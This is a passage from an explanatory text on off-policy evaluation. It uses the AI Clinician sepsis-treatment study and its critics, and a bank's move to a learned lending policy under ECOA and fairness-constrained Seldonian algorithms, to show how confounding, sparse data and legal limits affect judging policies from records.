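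More recently, *PERRY* (Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) tries to narrow the interval by adding artificial trajectories, such as those from a generative model, and using the real ones to correct the bias that the artificial ones introduce. In tests that included simulators and real hospital records, the intervals still covered the true values as often as they should. The correction has the same weakness as the doubly robust one, because it can correct the model's errors only where there are real trajectories to compare. Artificial data for an advertisement that the site has never shown, or a dose that no doctor has given, would go unchecked.

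## A sepsis treatment policy judged from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Blood pressure often falls dangerously low, and doctors in intensive care units raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs short of blood, but too much fluid can also kill. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, so hospital records show many different treatments for similar patients. An analyst can learn from that variety, but the records, unlike a good advertising log, contain neither randomly chosen treatments nor the probability of each choice.

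The best-known attempt to learn from such records is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues claimed that its choices were on average reliably better than those of human doctors. No doctor had treated a patient on its advice, so the claim depended entirely on off-policy evaluation.

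### Turning patients into states and doses into actions

Komorowski and colleagues derived the policy from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They tested it on a larger American database, owned by the medical device manufacturer Philips, that covers 2003 to 2016. They kept 17,083 sepsis admissions from Boston and 79,073 from Philips. The researchers excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units in the Philips database because those units' records of fluids or vasopressors were too sparse.

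The method had six steps:

1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour periods, and describe each period by 48 variables, such as age, other illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results.
2. Sort the periods into 750 clusters with similar values. Each cluster is a state, and the program treats all patients in a state alike, whatever happened to them earlier.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, one for no treatment and four for equal quarters of the doses that doctors gave. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.
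4. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, leaving out any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. (The Philips data did not include 90-day survival, so there the reward depended on survival in hospital.)
6. Start with a random policy, calculate the expected return of every action in every state, switch to the best action in each state, and repeat until nothing changes.

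The resulting policy gives less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. Patients in the Philips data received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues also excluded patients whose doctors had given up on treatment, reasoning that the last doses these patients received were not meant to save them. They identified them as patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the recorded period, and died within the next 24 hours. This exclusion removes deaths that followed the end of vasopressor treatment but keeps patients who came off the drugs in the same way and survived, which can make stopping the drugs appear safer than it is.

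### One policy out of 500

Komorowski and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times, each time with a different random 80% of the Boston patients and a different set of clusters. They evaluated each policy on the other 20%, about 3,400 patients, using weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. They then kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound.

This rule favours policies with strong evidence, but also those whose estimates are high by chance. Suppose all 500 policies were equally good and their estimates varied independently. The highest estimate would typically be about three standard errors above the true value. A 95% lower bound subtracts only 1.645 standard errors, so the highest bound would be about 1.4 standard errors above the true value. The 500 test groups overlapped, which would reduce this excess somewhat, but the Boston bound is no longer guaranteed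 to have 95% confidence.

Testing on the Philips data guards against this kind of luck, because those patients' records were not used to choose the policy. The median estimate on those data was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

These scores can be converted to death rates. Komorowski and colleagues discounted the reward by 1% for each four-hour period, so a patient who survived after 18 periods, the full 72 hours, contributed 100 × 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 84.3. If every trajectory were that long, the doctors' score of 56.9 would correspond to a mortality of about 16.2%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital, and the AI Clinician's score of 84.5 would mean that nobody died. If every trajectory lasted 14 periods, about the average in the Boston data, the AI Clinician's score would correspond to a mortality of about 2%.

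Better doses of fluid and vasopressor are unlikely to prevent nearly every death from sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues wrote more modestly that even a small percentage reduction in mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year. We would expect a score near the ceiling if a few patients had most of the weight and almost all of them survived. The narrow spread of the bootstrap estimates, with the middle half running only from 84.3 to 87.7, also fits this explanation, because resampling a handful of survivors can't add a death to the sample.

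Imperial College London, where several of the researchers worked, gave the public a simpler version of the result in Wighton's news release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

### Probabilities that nobody logged

Importance weights depend on how likely the doctors were to choose each action. Since nobody recorded that, the analyst has to estimate it by counting how often doctors gave each dose to patients in the same state.

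The 750 states and 25 actions give 18,750 probabilities to estimate. The 13,666 patients in the Boston training data supplied roughly 197,000 four-hour periods, an average of about ten for each combination of state and action. The doses doctors prefer appear far more often than that, and unusual doses much less often.

Small errors in these probabilities multiply. If doctors gave a dose 30% of the time and the analyst estimates 25%, the ratio is 1.2 times too large. After 13 such decisions, the patient's weight is 1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7 times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that affects every patient equally, but these errors differ from patient to patient, so some patients get too much weight and others too little.

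Komorowski and colleagues tested how much the choice of clustering matters by holding the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimating the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of them. In the other third, the records were not enough to separate the two policies with that confidence, although the patients and the AI Clinician's recommendations were the same.

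The clusters also affect the recommendations. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) derived sepsis policies from the same Boston database with 100 clusters, changing only the random starting point of the clustering program. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original one only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. A doctor has little reason to follow a program over a colleague when the program's advice depends this much on a random starting point.

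### Similar readings, different patients

Better counting can't remove confounding. In the earlier invented example, the hidden cause was how ill a patient looked, which nobody had written down. In an intensive care unit, the hospital may well have recorded such a cause, and the analyst may then have lost it by reducing each patient to one of 750 states.

Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same state, with the same average blood pressure over the past four hours. For 300 of them, the pressure is falling quickly. The doctors see this on the monitor and give vasopressors to 80% of these patients but only 10% of the rest.

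| | Received vasopressors | Received none |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure falling | 96 of 240 died (40%) | 30 of 60 died (50%) |
| Pressure steady | 7 of 70 died (10%) | 63 of 630 died (10%) |
| Everyone in the state | 103 of 310 died (33.2%) | 93 of 690 died (13.5%) |

The drug helps one group and makes no difference to the other. Suppose an analyst evaluates a policy that never gives it. Within the state, doctors withheld the drug 69% of the time, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.69 ≈ 1.45. The estimated mortality under the policy is 93 × 1.45 / 1,000 ≈ 13.5%, much better than the present 19.6%, but 22% of patients would actually die.

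The 69% is correct, but it averages two groups that the doctors treated very differently. If the states distinguished falling from steady pressure, untreated patients would get a weight of 5 if their pressure was falling and 1.11 if it was steady. The estimate would then be (30 × 5 + 63 × 1.11) / 1,000 ≈ 22%, the correct answer.

No statistical test on the records can show that every such variable is present. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend asking doctors whether the states contain everything that guides their decisions. They also saw what can happen when the states leave something out. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies favored minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried. The rule against rare transitions protects the AI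 Clinician from the most extreme forms of this error, but it would not help in the table above, where 690 patients went untreated.

### Thousands of patients who count as a few dozen

Even with perfect probabilities and no confounding, an estimate may depend on very few patients. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

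If all n patients have equal weights, the formula gives n. If one patient has all the weight, it gives 1. Here is an invented file of 4,000 patients:

| Patients | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 3,570 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 0.4 |
| 4,000 | | 3,435.7 | 300,400.4 |

The effective sample size is 3,435.7² / 300,400.4 ≈ 39. If the candidate's true mortality were 10%, an estimate as precise as one from 39 patients would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

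The problem was worse in the real records that Gottesman and colleagues used. They evaluated a policy that always gives the same dose in a given state, so any patient whose doctor departed from it even once had a weight of zero. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a nonzero weight. They called this count the effective sample size, and the formula above gives either the same number or a smaller one. Those 25 patients also had unusually short trajectories, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. If 8% of patients with such short stays die under any policy, a sample of 25 would still have a one in eight chance of including no deaths.

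Using a more conservative policy helps only a little. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action, which is as close to current practice as a policy without randomness can be. It matched the full treatment of 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by softening their policy for the evaluation, so that it takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Every patient then has a positive weight, but if the 24 other actions share the 1% equally, each has a probability of only about 0.0004. If the doctors' probabilities are the same, one disagreement with the policy makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. Patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy therefore have almost no influence on the result.

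Shorter periods would help with confounding, since blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours without the data showing it. But they would increase the number of decisions. If doctors agree with a policy in 80% of periods, 1.8% of patients will match it through 18 four-hour periods, while about one in ten million will match it through 72 one-hour periods. Hourly doses change less from one period to the next, so real agreement would probably be higher. Researchers were still working on this choice years later, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

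Komorowski, Celi and their colleague Faisal co-wrote these warnings, which appeared months before the AI Clinician. They also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) with Gottesman, Johansson and others. The guidelines tell readers of such studies to ask whether the program had every variable that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation really used, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. They conclude that records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

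### Why giving no drugs scored so well

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues had estimated the performance of a "zero-drug" policy, which gives no fluids or vasopressors to anyone. In most of their 500 models, this policy scored higher than the doctors did. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed this result and wrote in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that it "does not pass the smell test".

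Gottesman and colleagues had found the same result in their own experiments, where one weighted estimator ranked the no-treatment policy above every alternative. They attributed this to selection. Only patients who received neither treatment match the policy, and doctors give neither treatment to patients who are less ill.

Jeter and colleagues argued that this bias also inflated the AI Clinician's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. But if the AI Clinician recommends a different treatment, that patient has almost no weight in its score, so the death barely affects it. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the method using one-hour periods and data from 5,366 Boston patients who had received both treatments. Their version of the program scored well, yet for one patient it recommended no treatment through hours of dangerously low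 blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small, unusually sick group of patients, and that one patient proves nothing about a policy. They agreed that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. But they denied that the AI Clinician benefits from the same bias, because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors, and a policy that exploited the bias would give less.

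Both sides are partly right. Ignoring a patient who died does not in itself bias the estimate. If the states describe patients fully, others in the same state who received the recommended dose are given larger weights and represent that patient. Jeter and colleagues' argument works only if those others were healthier in some way that the states do not capture. But the reply shows only that the AI Clinician does not prefer to withhold vasopressors. It is easy to guess which patients match the zero-drug policy and why they did well. The patients who matched the AI Clinician's doses throughout may be just as unusual, though less obviously.

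The reply describes a check in which Komorowski and colleagues used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality came within a tenth of a percentage point of the real figure. This shows that the model can reproduce the data it was built from, but its predictions for a different policy could still be badly wrong. In the vasopressor example, a model fitted to the bottom row of the table would reproduce the 19.6% mortality under the doctors exactly and predict 13.5% without the drug.

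Komorowski and colleagues also defended their decision to reward only survival. Jeter and colleagues had wanted the program to get some reward for restoring blood pressure, which would let it learn from every dose. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but worsened survival. That is a good reason to reward survival alone, although doing so leaves only one outcome by which to judge a dozen or more decisions.

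The two sides largely agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for clinical use. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and said it needed prospective testing.

### Deaths plotted against doses

For a second kind of evidence in the 2018 paper, Komorowski and colleagues calculated the gap between the dose each patient's doctor gave and the dose the AI Clinician recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was close to zero and rose as the gap widened in either direction. This seems to show that patients do best when the doctor's dose happens to match the program's.

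Gottesman and colleagues drew the same curve for their own learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even if the recommended dose is always zero. The learned policy's curve looks similar because most of the doses it recommends are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give.

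Averaging hides further disagreements. Komorowski and colleagues point out in their reply that a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match. A random policy can also produce these curves, so they add almost nothing to the case for the AI Clinician.

### A simulated ward with two hidden variables

Nobody can find out from real records how wrong an estimate is. For *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) therefore built a small sepsis simulator in which they could check their estimates.

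Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and can receive antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate. The current policy was optimal for the simulator, except that it took a random alternative action 5% of the time.

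Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 trajectories from a simulator, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and derived a new policy from what remained. Weighted importance sampling and a model fitted to the records both ranked the new policy above the current one, but the new policy did much worse than the current one when they ran it in the simulator.

The two methods agreed because both lacked the same variables, so their agreement was no reason to trust the estimate more. A doubly robust estimate that combined them would not have revealed the error either.

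The simulator also shows how such a policy can fail. For each recorded patient, Oberst and Sontag used the fitted model to predict what would have happened to that same patient under the new policy. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would have gone home under the new policy. When Oberst and Sontag restored the hidden variables for one of these patients, they found that the new policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Abnormal glucose was fairly rare, so the model had learned that patients usually go home once the other three signs are normal and treatment stops.

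A hospital could use this method to choose which files a doctor should read. The doctor may find the missing fact in the notes, even though the program never had it. This is probably the most practical safeguard against confounding in records, but it works only if somebody wrote the fact down.

### Harm behind a better average

A policy's effect on one patient is harder to determine than its average effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients survive under the doctors and 910 would survive under a candidate policy. The candidate might save ten people and harm nobody, or it might save 100 who would have died under the doctors and kill 90 who would have lived. Even a perfect randomised trial can't distinguish these cases, because both give the same survival rates and no patient receives both treatments.

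Oberst and Sontag therefore had to add an assumption. Suppose a different treatment would multiply the chance of the outcome that occurred by at least as much as it would multiply the chance of some alternative. The assumption is, roughly, that the patient would not then have had that alternative instead. With two treatments and two outcomes, this implies that, among patients with the same recorded condition, a policy with a higher survival rate harms nobody. That may be reasonable for some treatments, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can test it.

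Results for separate groups can show some of the harm without this assumption. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients have diabetes, and the number of them who survive falls from 180 to 160 under the candidate, while the number of survivors among the other 800 rises from 720 to 750. The overall gain is still ten lives, but at least 20 diabetic patients who would otherwise have survived die under the candidate. A hospital might respond by using the candidate only for patients without diabetes. However, a small effective sample makes this analysis almost impossible from records. If the effective sample is 39 patients and a fifth have diabetes, the estimate for diabetic patients depends on about eight people.

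Evaluators can also look for dangerous decisions directly instead of waiting for enough deaths. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and checked the AI Clinician against them. This kind of check needs no importance weights, because a doctor can judge a recommendation dangerous without knowing how the patient fared. But it can find only hazards that somebody has thought to list.

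### From the records to the ward

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges the evidence for a medical policy in six rungs. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and don't replace them. The last column applies the scheme to the AI Clinician.

| Rung | What the evidence must establish | The AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, actions and rewards make clinical sense | Survival is a sensible reward, but four-hour periods are coarse |
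| Identification | The records can support the comparison | Rare transitions left out, but hidden severity remains possible |
| Estimation | The policy improves expected outcomes | A high estimate that may depend on few patients |
| Stress testing | The result survives plausible changes | A second database, delayed laboratory results and a hazard analysis |
| Prospective study | The policy helps when doctors use it | Outside the 2018 study, which called for it |
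| Lifecycle | The benefit lasts after launch | Possible only once a hospital uses the policy |

According to Zhao, most research on medical reinforcement learning still derives policies from past records, and studies of acute care commonly use only one or two intensive-care databases. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* likewise describes most of the evidence on fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. Another review, *Transforming sepsis management*, reports that prospective trials support fewer than 10% of the AI-enabled medical devices that American regulators have approved.

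Hospitals can begin the prospective stage by running the program silently on live data, which is called shadow mode or silent deployment. The databases used to train the AI Clinician list each laboratory result at the time staff took the sample, but doctors receive the result later, so the program learned from information that a doctor did not yet have. Komorowski and colleagues simulated the delay by moving the slow tests four hours later, and the estimate hardly changed. A silent run would include the actual delays, along with missing readings and faulty sensors. It would also show whether a policy learned from patients treated in 2012 or earlier still makes sense on a modern ward.

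But the doctors still choose every treatment, so a longer silent run only produces more records of the current policy, with the same weighting problem and possible confounding. The hospital could make the new records more useful by asking doctors to note their reasons whenever their choice differs from the hidden recommendation, for instance through a short form that doesn't reveal the recommendation. Those reasons are the most likely place to find the missing variables. A silent run also raises an ethical problem, since the program may produce information that could help a patient but that the doctor never sees.

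A hospital eventually has to let the advice influence treatment to learn whether it helps. The score of 84.5 is too fragile to justify that alone, but clinical equipoise might. Komorowski and colleagues say in their reply that doctors remain uncertain about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors. If each recommended dose is one that competent doctors already give to similar patients, a small monitored trial gives patients little that they might not have received anyway. On this view, researchers use the records to find a policy and screen out reckless doses, then use the trial to measure the benefit.

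The AI Clinician only partly meets that condition. In 513 of its 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. A cautious trial could leave the other 237 states to the doctors. But even when each recommended dose is common, the full sequence can be very rare. If doctors choose the recommended action 30% of the time at each of 13 decisions, only about one patient in six million receives the whole sequence.

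A trial would also not test the same policy that Komorowski and colleagues evaluated, because doctors can accept, change or ignore advice. Researchers have studied this with simulated cases. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios with the AI Clinician's suggested doses. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation with both safe and unsafe recommendations, which an independent panel of specialists had reviewed. It also points out that a program that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend a dose the doctor would not have chosen, and that a harmful recommendation looks the same to the doctor. Doctors who reject every surprising dose will avoid the program's errors but lose most of its benefit. Advice may also affect decisions less directly,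 which Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) consider in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

A trial should therefore randomise whether doctors receive the advice and count every patient in both groups, including those whose doctors rejected the advice. Comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with patients whose doctors rejected it would reintroduce the confounding, because doctors reject advice for reasons that may not be in the records.

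## A lending policy that could break discrimination law

Hospital doctors treat similar patients differently, for reasons they may not write down. A bank that approves loans by a fixed automatic rule has almost the opposite problem. Its rule uses only the fields in the application, so nothing outside the records can have influenced a decision, but applicants with the same fields always get the same decision. Applicants the bank refused also leave no repayments to learn from.

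Suppose the bank wants to replace this rule with a learned policy. It can't simply try the new policy for a month and look at the results, because the trial itself may be illegal.

### A refusal during a test

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive income from public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. Under the liability provisions, which follow § 1691d in the U.S. Code, a lender that breaks the Act is liable to each aggrieved applicant for any actual damages. The provisions contain no exception for a lender that was only running a test.

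Suppose the learned policy refuses 60 women in its first month whom it would have approved if they had been men. The bank notices and goes back to the old rule, but it has already broken the law 60 times, and each woman has five years to sue. Besides actual damages, a court can award each of them up to $10,000 in punitive damages, or up to $600,000 in total if they sue separately. In a class action, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1% of the bank's net worth, whichever is less.

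The bank can't plead a computer error either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes most of the rules under ECOA. Its *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* excuses inadvertent errors only for certain duties, such as sending notices and keeping records, and the ban on discrimination is not one of them.

The bank has a stronger reason than the hospital to study the policy before trying it, because an unlawful refusal is still unlawful if the overall result is good. A drug trial can be lawful even if the drug turns out to harm patients. The bank can at least run the policy on incoming applications without acting on its decisions, and see whom it would have refused.

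### Unequal effects after the 2026 rule

In that example, the policy treated women differently because of their sex, which lawyers call disparate treatment. A policy can also apply a neutral requirement, such as five years with the same employer, that excludes more women than men. Lawyers call this disparate impact. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for such cases.

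The CFPB removed that statement in its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on April 22, 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The official commentary keeps one exception, for neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and that someone designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people. A lender that picks a variable because it tracks race still breaks the law, but if a lender's program finds such a variable without anyone intending it, the lender probably doesn't break ECOA as the CFPB now reads it.

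The Bureau argued that ECOA has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions, and that earlier regulators had relied only on the legislative history. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. In May, two advocacy groups and two analytics companies sued in Washington, arguing that the phrase "on the basis of" does cover effects (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21. The two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Boston (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending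 Protections*).

If a court strikes the rule down, ECOA still protects lenders who followed it in good faith, but only from liability under ECOA itself. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows claims based on unequal effects. ECOA also leaves stricter state laws in force. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over allegations including that its automated underwriting had unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. A lender that operates in many states therefore has good reason to measure these effects.

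### Reasons and records

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, these must be the principal factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to repayment.

One method it accepts is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and to name the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is easy when the total is a sum of points for separate factors, but a neural network may combine hundreds of inputs without giving any of them its own score. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew a 2022 circular about notices for decisions made with complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty in the regulation remains.

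The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with the information they used and the reasons they gave. That is too short for off-policy evaluation, because a borrower may default in the fourth year of a five-year loan. A bank that has deleted the application by then can no longer connect the default with what it knew when it approved the loan.

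A scoring system that takes account of age must also meet professional statistical standards, and the lender must revalidate it on its own data. The system may not use any other protected characteristic as a variable. Banking regulators revised their own guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The revision also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

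### No repayments below 650

Suppose the bank's current policy approves everyone with a credit score of 650 or more and refuses everyone else. The candidate would lower the cutoff to 600. A loan that the borrower repays earns the bank $1,000, and a default costs it $9,000, so the bank breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. These are last year's invented records:

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Defaults | Profit |
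|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700–749 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 150 (3%) | $3,500,000 |
| 650–699 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 240 (8%) | $600,000 |
| 600–649 | 2,000 | 0 | unknown | 0 |

The candidate policy would earn an extra $800,000 if 6% of the last group would default, but lose $2 million if 20% would. The records are equally consistent with both default rates.

Reweighting can't help, because the policy that produced the data never approved anyone with a score of 620. The importance weight for such an approval is 1 divided by 0, and the data contain no such loan to apply it to. The 2,000 refusals get a weight of 0, since the candidate policy would never refuse these people. Plain importance weighting therefore gives $4.1 million / 10,000 = $410 per applicant, as though the new loans would exactly break even. With a 20% default rate, the true figure would be $210.

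Unlike a click, a loan can lose money, so the bank lacks the website's protection against missing actions. Weighted importance sampling is even worse because it divides by the 8,000 applicants with a positive weight and gives $512.50, as though the new borrowers would repay as well as the old ones.

A fitted model's prediction for the new group is a guess. A straight line through the two observed default rates, 8% and 3%, predicts that 13% of the new group will default, for a loss of $600,000. A logistic curve, the standard choice for probabilities, also fits both observed rates perfectly but predicts 19.6% and a loss of about $1.9 million.

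### Evidence about refused applicants

The most direct remedy is to approve a few of these applicants at random. If the bank gives each of the 2,000 a 10% chance, it will make about 200 loans, each with a weight of 10, which restores support. If 24 of the 200 borrowers default, the estimated default rate is 12%, with a 95% margin of about 4.5 points either way. The bank would then have lost $40,000 and still not know whether the group is profitable.

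The bank may need more than 200 loans to prove that the policy is profitable. With 200 loans, it needs 12 or fewer defaults to show with 95% confidence that the default rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 6%, this will happen only a little over half the time.

Random approvals are easier to defend legally than a trial of the whole policy, since they only add approvals and give everyone in the group the same chance. But the bank must select the borrowers at random. If loan officers pick the 200 who seem most reliable, they reintroduce the confounding that the automatic rule had avoided. The borrowers also take a risk, because a default can damage their credit for years.

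A bank can use outside data without trying its policy on any new applicants. Some refused applicants will have borrowed elsewhere, and credit bureaus may have records of whether they repaid. However, another lender chose those people, perhaps for reasons that the bank can't see, and lent to them on different terms. The CFPB allows lenders to develop scoring systems from pooled data, but each lender must validate the system on its own data once it has some.

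The bank can also calculate a range without guessing. With no assumptions, the new group could add at most $2 million if nobody defaults and lose at most $18 million if everyone does. If the bank assumes that people with lower scores default at least as often as the group above them, it can gain at most $400,000. If it also assumes that they default at most three times as often, it can lose at most $2.8 million. Each assumption narrows the range, and anyone who doubts one can see how much it changes the result. On these figures, a cautious bank would keep the old cutoff or pay for some random approvals.

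### A test for unequal approvals

Checking the policy for discrimination is easier in one way, because approval rates don't depend on whether applicants repay. The bank can run the candidate policy on old applications and count how many men and women it would approve.

Thomas, Castro da Silva, Barto and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, built such checks into the learning program. They called their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines each undesirable behaviour by a function g that is positive when a solution shows the behaviour, and chooses a tolerated probability of error δ. The designer then looks for an algorithm a that does well on its main objective, subject to

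Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns. With several behaviours, each has its own g and δ. "No Solution Found" always counts as acceptable.

The algorithm uses the split-data test from the advertising case, but now computes an upper bound on g and returns the solution only if that bound is zero or less. The main objective and the harm no longer have to be combined in one reward, so a lender can maximise profit while separately limiting unequal approvals, without putting a dollar value on a discriminatory refusal.

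Suppose the lender requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's. (This ratio comes from guidelines on employment, where regulators treat a lower one as a warning sign.) Then

g = 0.8 × men's approval rate − women's approval rate.

If the candidate would approve 60% of men and 51% of women, g is 0.48 − 0.51 = −0.03, and the policy is acceptable. The algorithm has to establish this from a sample. With 500 men and 500 women in the test data and the observed rates equal to the true ones, the 95% upper bound is −0.03 + 1.645 × 0.0284 ≈ +0.017, so the algorithm returns nothing. This is how often it would turn down this acceptable policy, using the normal approximation:

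| Test applicants of each sex | Chance of "No Solution Found" |
|---|---|
| 500 | 72% |
| 1,200 | 50% |
| 2,800 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 5% |

Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need the approximation, takes about 6,600 applicants of each sex for an even chance of passing.

The bank may not know applicants' race or sex, because US lenders generally may not ask for either outside mortgages. Some lenders infer them from names and addresses instead. Suppose a policy approves 60% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.75, but a fifth of the people in each inferred group actually belong to the other. The measured approval rates would be 57% and 48%, a ratio of 0.84, so the policy would pass a test that requires at least 0.8. Collecting more data labeled the same way would not correct the error.

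The user also has to choose the right g. If 80% of men and 60% of women would repay, a policy that approved exactly the people who would repay would fail the 80% test. A lender could instead compare approval rates among people who would repay, but that requires repayment outcomes that are missing for the 600–649 group.

### Grades and insulin

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tried the method on the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. They used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's grades for the first three semesters. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions had to keep the difference between the average errors for men and women within a set limit, with 95% confidence, and did so with little loss of accuracy.

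Their other main experiment was on insulin. People with type 1 diabetes often calculate the dose for a meal by a formula:

dose = carbohydrates / carbohydrate ratio + (blood glucose − target) / correction factor

A doctor chooses the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor for each patient. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a ratio of 10 gives 6 units of insulin, while a ratio of 8 gives 7.5. The larger dose may bring down a patient's high glucose, but too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours.

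A learning program can improve its overall score for glucose control while making dangerous lows more common. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues therefore added a constraint that low glucose must not increase compared with the current treatment. Their Seldonian algorithm used data from a simulated patient's days on the current settings to evaluate new ones, and changed the settings only if the new ones passed the test. An ordinary learning program often chose settings that increased low glucose, while the Seldonian algorithm rarely did but needed more data before changing any settings. They offered it as a proof of principle, and no real patient used it.

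### Learning from logged loans

In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, Metevier, Giguere, Brockman and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to policies learned from logged decisions. Each case consists of one decision, and the log shows the result of only the action taken. Their algorithm, RobinHood, applies the same split-data test and uses importance weights to bound each fairness measure. They proved that it returns an unfair policy no more often than the user allows, and tested it on online tutoring, loans and predictions of reoffending.

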